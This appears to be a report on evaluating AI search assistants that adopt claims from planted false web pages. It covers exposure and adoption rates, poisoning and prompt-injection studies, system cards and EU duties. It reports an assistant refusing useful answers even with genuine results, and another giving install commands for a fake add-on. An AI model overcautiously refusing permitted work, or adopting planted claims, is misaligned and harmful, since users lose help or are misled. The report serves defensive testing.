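In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so people with abnormal results might think they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for the exact searches the newspaper had named. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* reports that a search for "lft reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function tests, still produced the same faulty information.

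TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reported that those rewordings had also stopped producing summaries a few hours after the story appeared. Two days later, Gizmodo found that the two original searches still produced none. These checks show that Google removed summaries for more searches, but not whether its AI would now give better ranges. Summaries also disappeared for the queries that NPR reported to Microsoft, so we can't tell whether Microsoft's AI would now answer those better either.

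To check a repair properly, the tester has to prepare before reporting the error. That means writing several groups of questions, recording the answers to all of them, and sending the provider only one group. In an invented example, the pet-transport firm has published false articles about several ferries, and the tester asks 20 questions in each group:

| Questions | False answers before | After a correction to the reported questions | After a general repair |
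|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the provider | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewordings | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Other ferries the firm has written about | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Other languages | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| All 80 | 48 (60%) | 36 (45%) | 8 (10%) |

The narrow correction lowers the overall rate by 15 points, and anyone who repeated only the reported questions would find no false answers. In the other three groups, the assistant gave 36 false answers both before and after the correction, so the weakness remains. The score improved only because the provider knew part of the test. ChatGPT's reduced use of the Ballot Brief after the Post contacted OpenAI is hard to interpret for the same reason.

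A fifth group should contain questions the assistant already answered well, such as whether the ferry takes bicycles. If it starts to refuse these, the provider has reduced false answers by making the assistant less useful.

The tester can also find out what kind of repair the provider made. If the false article no longer appears among the retrieved pages, the model is less exposed to it but may be just as likely to repeat false claims from pages it does retrieve. If the tester can supply pages to the same model, they can ask the question again with a saved copy of the article and see whether the model still repeats the claim. If it does, a copy of the article on another site could bring the false answer back. The tester can also use a new harmless test page, on a subject the provider has never seen, to check whether the repair works for subjects other than the ferry.

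The tester should repeat all the groups after one week, four weeks and eight weeks, collecting at least two answers per question each time, because blocked articles can return at new addresses and an old correction may not carry over to a new model. It also helps to put the same questions to another company's assistant, where nobody has requested a repair. If its answers improve as much, the likely cause is a change on the web, such as news coverage of the original error, rather than the repair.

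Even a thorough check covers only the kinds of failure that someone has noticed. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when an AI answer about health causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. An outsider who wants to test questions related to the liver ranges therefore has to guess which ones people ask. The provider could remove personal details from its logs and give an independent tester a random sample of these questions.

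## What testing before release can show about live search

A test before release can only show how an assistant performs on the web as it is that week, even if the sample of users' questions is perfect. The provider controls the model and perhaps the search service, but not the web, which keeps changing after the test ends.

### The case against release tests

Suppose a company tests a travel assistant in May and launches it in June. In the May test, exposure is 1%, and 20% of the exposed answers repeat the false claim, so the share of all answers that mislead the user in this way is

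$$\text{failure rate} = \text{exposure} \times \text{adoption} = 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.002$$

That gives a failure rate of 0.2%, or one answer in 500. Over the summer, the pet-transport firm and its imitators publish thousands of false pages about ferries, and exposure rises to 30%. If adoption stays at 20%, the failure rate rises to 6%, or about one answer in 17. Failures are then 30 times as common, although nobody has changed the model.

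The company could not have foreseen this in May, because the pages did not exist yet. Asking more questions would only have given it a more precise figure for May. Similarly, no test before 20 October could have included the fake video about James Talarico. People who write false pages also have an advantage over the tester, since they can try their pages on the finished assistant until one works.

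The May test might not even measure that month's failure rate accurately. If the true rate is 0.2%, a test of 500 independent answers has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

### The case for conditional claims

Unlike the exposure rate, the adoption rate describes what the assistant does once it has retrieved a false page, so a tester can measure it without waiting for such pages to appear. The result is conditional on the assistant retrieving pages like the ones tested. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) compares its method to the simulators that developers use to put self-driving cars through extreme conditions. A simulator can show how a car handles a storm but not how often the car will encounter one, and the adoption rate likewise doesn't show how often the assistant will retrieve false pages.

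Planting false pages also yields far more exposed answers than waiting for them to turn up. If 1% of ordinary questions bring up a false page, 500 questions yield about five exposed answers. If the tester adds a false page to the search results for every question, all 500 answers are exposed, which is enough to estimate an adoption rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points either way.

Some evidence suggests that results from testing before release remain valid beyond the week of the test. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) planted one unreliable page at a time among genuine search results. The page misled the assistant about as often when they changed the date for which they generated it, and the test still worked when they surrounded the old page with newer genuine ones.

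A conditional claim about "pages like these" is limited to the kinds of evidence in the test, so its usefulness depends on whether the tester included the kinds that users will later encounter.

### When adoption changes too

The calculation for the travel assistant held adoption at 20% while exposure rose, which is probably too optimistic. The adoption rate is an average over different mixtures of pages, and flooding changes those mixtures. It makes an answer more likely to rely on several false pages that agree, and it can push the reliable page that contradicts them out of the results.

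Let $e_m$ be the share of answers for which the assistant retrieves mixture $m$, and $a_m$ its adoption rate with that mixture. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_m e_m \times a_m$$

Here are invented figures for the travel assistant:

| Pages retrieved | Adoption | Share of answers in May | Share of answers in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false page and a rebuttal | 10% | 0.8% | 10% |
| One false page, no rebuttal | 60% | 0.2% | 5% |
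| Three false pages and a rebuttal | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| Three false pages, no rebuttal | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Total exposure | | 1% | 30% |
| Failure rate | | 0.2% | 14.5% |

In the May column, average adoption is 20%, as before. By August it has risen to 48%, and the failure rate is 14.5% instead of 6%, even though the model still responds to each mixture exactly as it did in May.

The company can measure the whole adoption column before launch, including the two mixtures that nobody retrieved in May. The last column is the only one it must measure after launch. The objection is therefore a reason to test many mixtures, and it rules out only a release test that reports a single average.

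### What one false page can do

Researchers first tested attacks that plant text in closed document collections. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* notes that PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this kind, needed only a few planted passages to make a model give a false answer chosen by the attacker. More recent tests imitate a web search and keep the planted pages off the real web.

Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, each with an innocent question and one AI-written unreliable page, which they placed below five genuine results. The cases covered misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions. They ran each case three times on 17 models. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer 90.5% of the time when it received the results of one search, 77.8% when it chose its own searches, and 57.4% in a set-up that plans and reviews its own research. The safest combination,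 Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, gave the harmful answer 4.6% of the time.

Much of the benefit came from searching more. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell from 74% when it could stop early to 37% when Dong and colleagues made it use all nine of its permitted searches. A company that cuts the number of searches after launch to save money may therefore lose part of the safety it measured.

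Dong and colleagues describe their figure as a measure of susceptibility, not an estimate of how often real assistants fail. Their selection of cases is another reason for caution, because they kept only those in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, behaved well without the planted page but was misled by it. Pages that have already fooled one model are probably more persuasive than the average bad page. The comparison between models is therefore more useful than the absolute rates.

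In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so that no model could know the answers from training. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could keep searching and the true articles were still there. It made about 6.5 searches and page visits per question with or without the false article, so it hardly looked further when the sources disagreed. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human scores come from a small sample from one of four invented worlds, but they show that the questions were answerable.

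Two tests found that a search result's rank had almost no effect. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave false documents to research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were near the top of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it and 64.5% when they were near the bottom. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also found no significant difference between positions. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the top result too much, but they tested only that position. A tester with a limited number of runs should probably use them to test something other than position.

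Timing had a much larger effect. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the agent adopted false claims in 40.5% of reports when the false documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before it wrote its report. An agent that finds a false page early has time to find better ones.

Newer models can be much better at resisting false pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested 13 models on questions that ask for a product or service, with false pages promoting a particular one. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted option in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 264. But those 264 cases use only 44 questions. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to give the same answer however the false pages are written, its true rate for new questions could be as high as about 7%.

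### More pages, copies and rebuttals

Several tests varied the number of false pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* did this with Gemini 3 Flash. Zhu and colleagues did it with six combinations of open research software and model, and with Google's Gemini Deep Research. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) used a simulated web that returned ten documents per search. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often models accepted a claim after reading either one news report or copies of it from three outlets.

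| Test | One false page | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, different sources that agree | 39% | 77% | – |
| Open research agents | 54.7% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 27% | 54% | 50–56% |
| Simulated web | 88.1% | – | at least 98% |
| Llama 3.2, copied report | 6% | 71% | – |
| Gemini Pro, copied report | 64% | 76% | – |

The rows measure different things, so their levels can't be compared. The effect of adding pages also differs between them. Nearly all the damage to the open research agents came from the first page, while Llama 3.2 rarely adopted a claim that appeared in one report but usually adopted one that appeared in three. A tester therefore can't measure adoption with one page and use a general curve to calculate it for larger numbers of pages.

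Results also depend on whether the pages look independent. Gemini 3 Flash became no more likely to recommend a product when the same source appeared two or three times. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found much the same for Gemini Pro, which accepted 61% of claims after three copies from one outlet. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when the three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from different outlets. Rewriting the copies in different words raised Gemini Pro's acceptance to 100%. A test that repeats one page would miss the effects of different outlets and different wording, and a propaganda network that translates and republishes its articles could produce either effect.

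Telling the model about the copying can make it reject true claims as well as false ones. When a note explained that the three reports had one source, Gemini Pro rejected every claim. It had accepted 64% after reading a single report with no note.

The best evidence on rebuttals comes from a slightly different setting, in which AI agents read notes left by other agents. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that models repeated a false note 97% to 99% of the time when it stood alone. With one true note beside it, they gave only the false version in 15% of answers, although many other answers mentioned both. With three or more false notes against one true one, that figure rose to 42%. Web pages differ from shared notes, but these results are a good reason to include the same combinations in a release test.

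The apparent source also matters. Zhu and colleagues found adoption of 61.0% for false documents written like research papers and 37.5% for those written like social media posts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a false claim far more often when it seems to come from a credible source than when the user merely believes it. Claims presented as the output of a lookup tool were especially influential, and search results reach the model in much the same form.

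### Familiar questions and excessive caution

Rousseau and colleagues come closest to providing the table of mixtures that a release test needs. They replaced the search service with a program that writes a new document for every query. They then varied the share of documents that were accurate, relevant or from a trustworthy-looking source, changing one property at a time and setting its share at 0%, 50% or 100%. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

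When every document was false, GPT-5-mini still correctly answered 60% of a set of questions from HotpotQA, an older test based on Wikipedia. The model already knew many of the answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions it could rarely answer without help, its score and those of the other systems fell almost to zero. A release test made up of familiar questions will therefore make an assistant look more resistant to false pages than it will be on new subjects, where the fewest accurate pages contradict them. The tester should ask every question once with search off and report the questions the model already knew separately.

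A model can also score well by refusing to answer. Rousseau and colleagues give full credit for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and

$$1 - \rho$$

for declining, where $\rho$ measures how reliable the available documents are. Declining earns full credit when all the evidence is bad ($\rho = 0$) and nothing when all of it is good ($\rho = 1$). An assistant that always refuses would thus do well only in the worst conditions. The formula gives no credit for declining when good evidence exists, so it needs tests with good pages as well as bad ones.

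That risk is real even for the model with the best record. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini by asking them to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act as personal assistants. With only genuine search results, Claude refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases, and GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable one in all ten. After the researchers added false pages about an add-on that didn't exist, Claude refused again and GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time. A test with only false pages would have given Claude a perfect score without showing that it also refused when the results were genuine.

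### Testing the parts separately

A provider has to test the model together with the pages it retrieves, because checking each separately can miss unsafe output. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieved documents and found that retrieval can make a model less safe. Even a safe model combined with safe documents sometimes produced unsafe text.

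A model that can recognise a false page may still rely on it when researching a report, so testing recognition alone is not enough. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five AI models with web access had all identified as misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents, which still adopted the false conclusions. An agent writing a report may never stop to check a document the way a model does when checking is its only task.

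The search service is worth testing separately, because the provider can also make conditional claims about exposure. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) mixed deliberately false pages into a collection and measured what different ranking methods returned. A standard keyword method had an exposure rate of 19%. Methods that use a language model to rank pages had lower rates but cost much more to run. A provider could repeat the test with different shares of false pages to learn how quickly exposure rises as that share grows.

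### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card or model card with a major model to describe how they tested it. The cards and related posts from 2026 cover several aspects of testing live search.

Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of election conversations with several turns. It also reports that safety instructions in the Claude app improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the developer interface without those instructions. In a separate test for the midterms, Anthropic used more than 600 versions of about 200 election questions to check whether Claude would start a web search. This test covers only the first step in producing an answer, so a model could pass by searching every time and still base its answers on bad pages.

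OpenAI's September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists prompt injection (instructions planted in a page) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports tests in realistic browsing environments. Anthropic also tests for prompt injection, using attackers who adapt their methods and a live programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

Such tests are valuable, but how well a model resists planted instructions is a poor guide to whether it will adopt false claims, because a false page contains no instruction to refuse. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports that hidden instructions worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3% of cases, while three ordinary-looking pages that agreed with each other worked in 72.7%. Dong and colleagues saw a similar gap with GPT-5, which never obeyed a planted instruction when it chose its own searches but did fail in other categories.

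Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some fields. These dates help a tester choose questions that depend on search, though a single cutoff date may not be enough for every field. The model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach, so they need both documents.

The most useful addition to these cards would be a table of adoption rates for different mixtures of pages, measured in the product people use, because results for a model alone may not carry over. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, running the models inside OpenClaw lowered the failure rate for two of them but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 31.4% to 34.1%. Gemini's rate rose by almost 32 points for pages that posed as official institutions.

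### Duties after release

European law already treats some of this as a continuing duty. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), the service had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has four months from the decision to comply.

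It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on elections and public debate. The Act requires a new assessment every year and before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Fernandez (2026), in *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU*, lists further duties, including a yearly independent audit and data access for approved researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

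Access to data could matter most for testing, because an outsider can plant pages to measure adoption but needs the provider's records to measure exposure. It is not yet clear whether researchers will get lists of retrieved pages. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the European Commission to settle many such questions only as it supervises ChatGPT over the coming months.

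The EU's AI Act contains a more direct duty to monitor a product after release, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. A general search assistant isn't automatically high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

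American guidance is voluntary and at an early stage. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and a review of research. It categorizes the kinds of monitoring and the open problems, and records practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods. According to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems*, which cites the NIST report, there are no validated methods or agreed measures yet for monitoring AI systems in use. A provider can therefore have a legal duty to monitor its assistant but no standard test that would fulfill that duty.

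### A release statement

Until such a standard exists, a provider can at least publish the conditions of its test. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of how AI agents use news articles, is a good example of how to record them. The study saved ten articles for each question, gave every model the same articles in the same shuffled order, and started each run in a fresh conversation. It also reported the software version and the limits on time and model calls.

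For the invented travel assistant, the statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 3.1, the company's own instructions, up to five searches per question, ten results per search |
| Live test | 200 questions asked once each, 4–10 May, from three cities, in English |
| Exposure | 2 of 200 answers (1%; 95% range 0.1% to 3.6%) |
| Planted test | 100 questions the model couldn't answer without search, four answers each for every mixture of pages |
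| Adoption | 10%, 60%, 30% and 90% for the four mixtures |
| Unneeded refusals | 3% with reliable pages only |
| Pages | Full copies of all pages, in the order the model received them, stored with the queries |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, more than three false pages, pages written after trying out this assistant |

The statement should also say which changes would void which results, since they don't all expire together:

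| Change after release | Exposure result | Adoption results |
|---|---|---|
| New pages appear on the web | Measure again | Still valid for the mixtures tested |
| The search service changes its index or ranking | Measure again | Still valid for the mixtures tested |
| A kind of false page appears that the test did not include | Measure again | Add the new kind to the planted test |
| The company changes the instructions or search limits | Measure again | Void |
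| The company replaces the model | Measure again, because the new model may write different queries | Void |

The company should therefore repeat the planted test before every change to the model, the instructions or the search limits, and measure exposure in every round of regular monitoring. It should also write new planted pages every few months, even if nothing else has changed, because people who want to mislead the assistant will have had time to learn what works.

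The adoption figures also help the company decide in advance when to act. Suppose it wants to keep failures below 1% of answers. If the assistant only encounters single false pages alongside a rebuttal, failures reach 1% when this happens in 10% of answers. If it only encounters sets of three false pages that agree, with no rebuttal, failures reach 1% when this happens in about 1.1% of answers. The company therefore has to monitor each mixture separately, because a threshold for total exposure can't distinguish between them.
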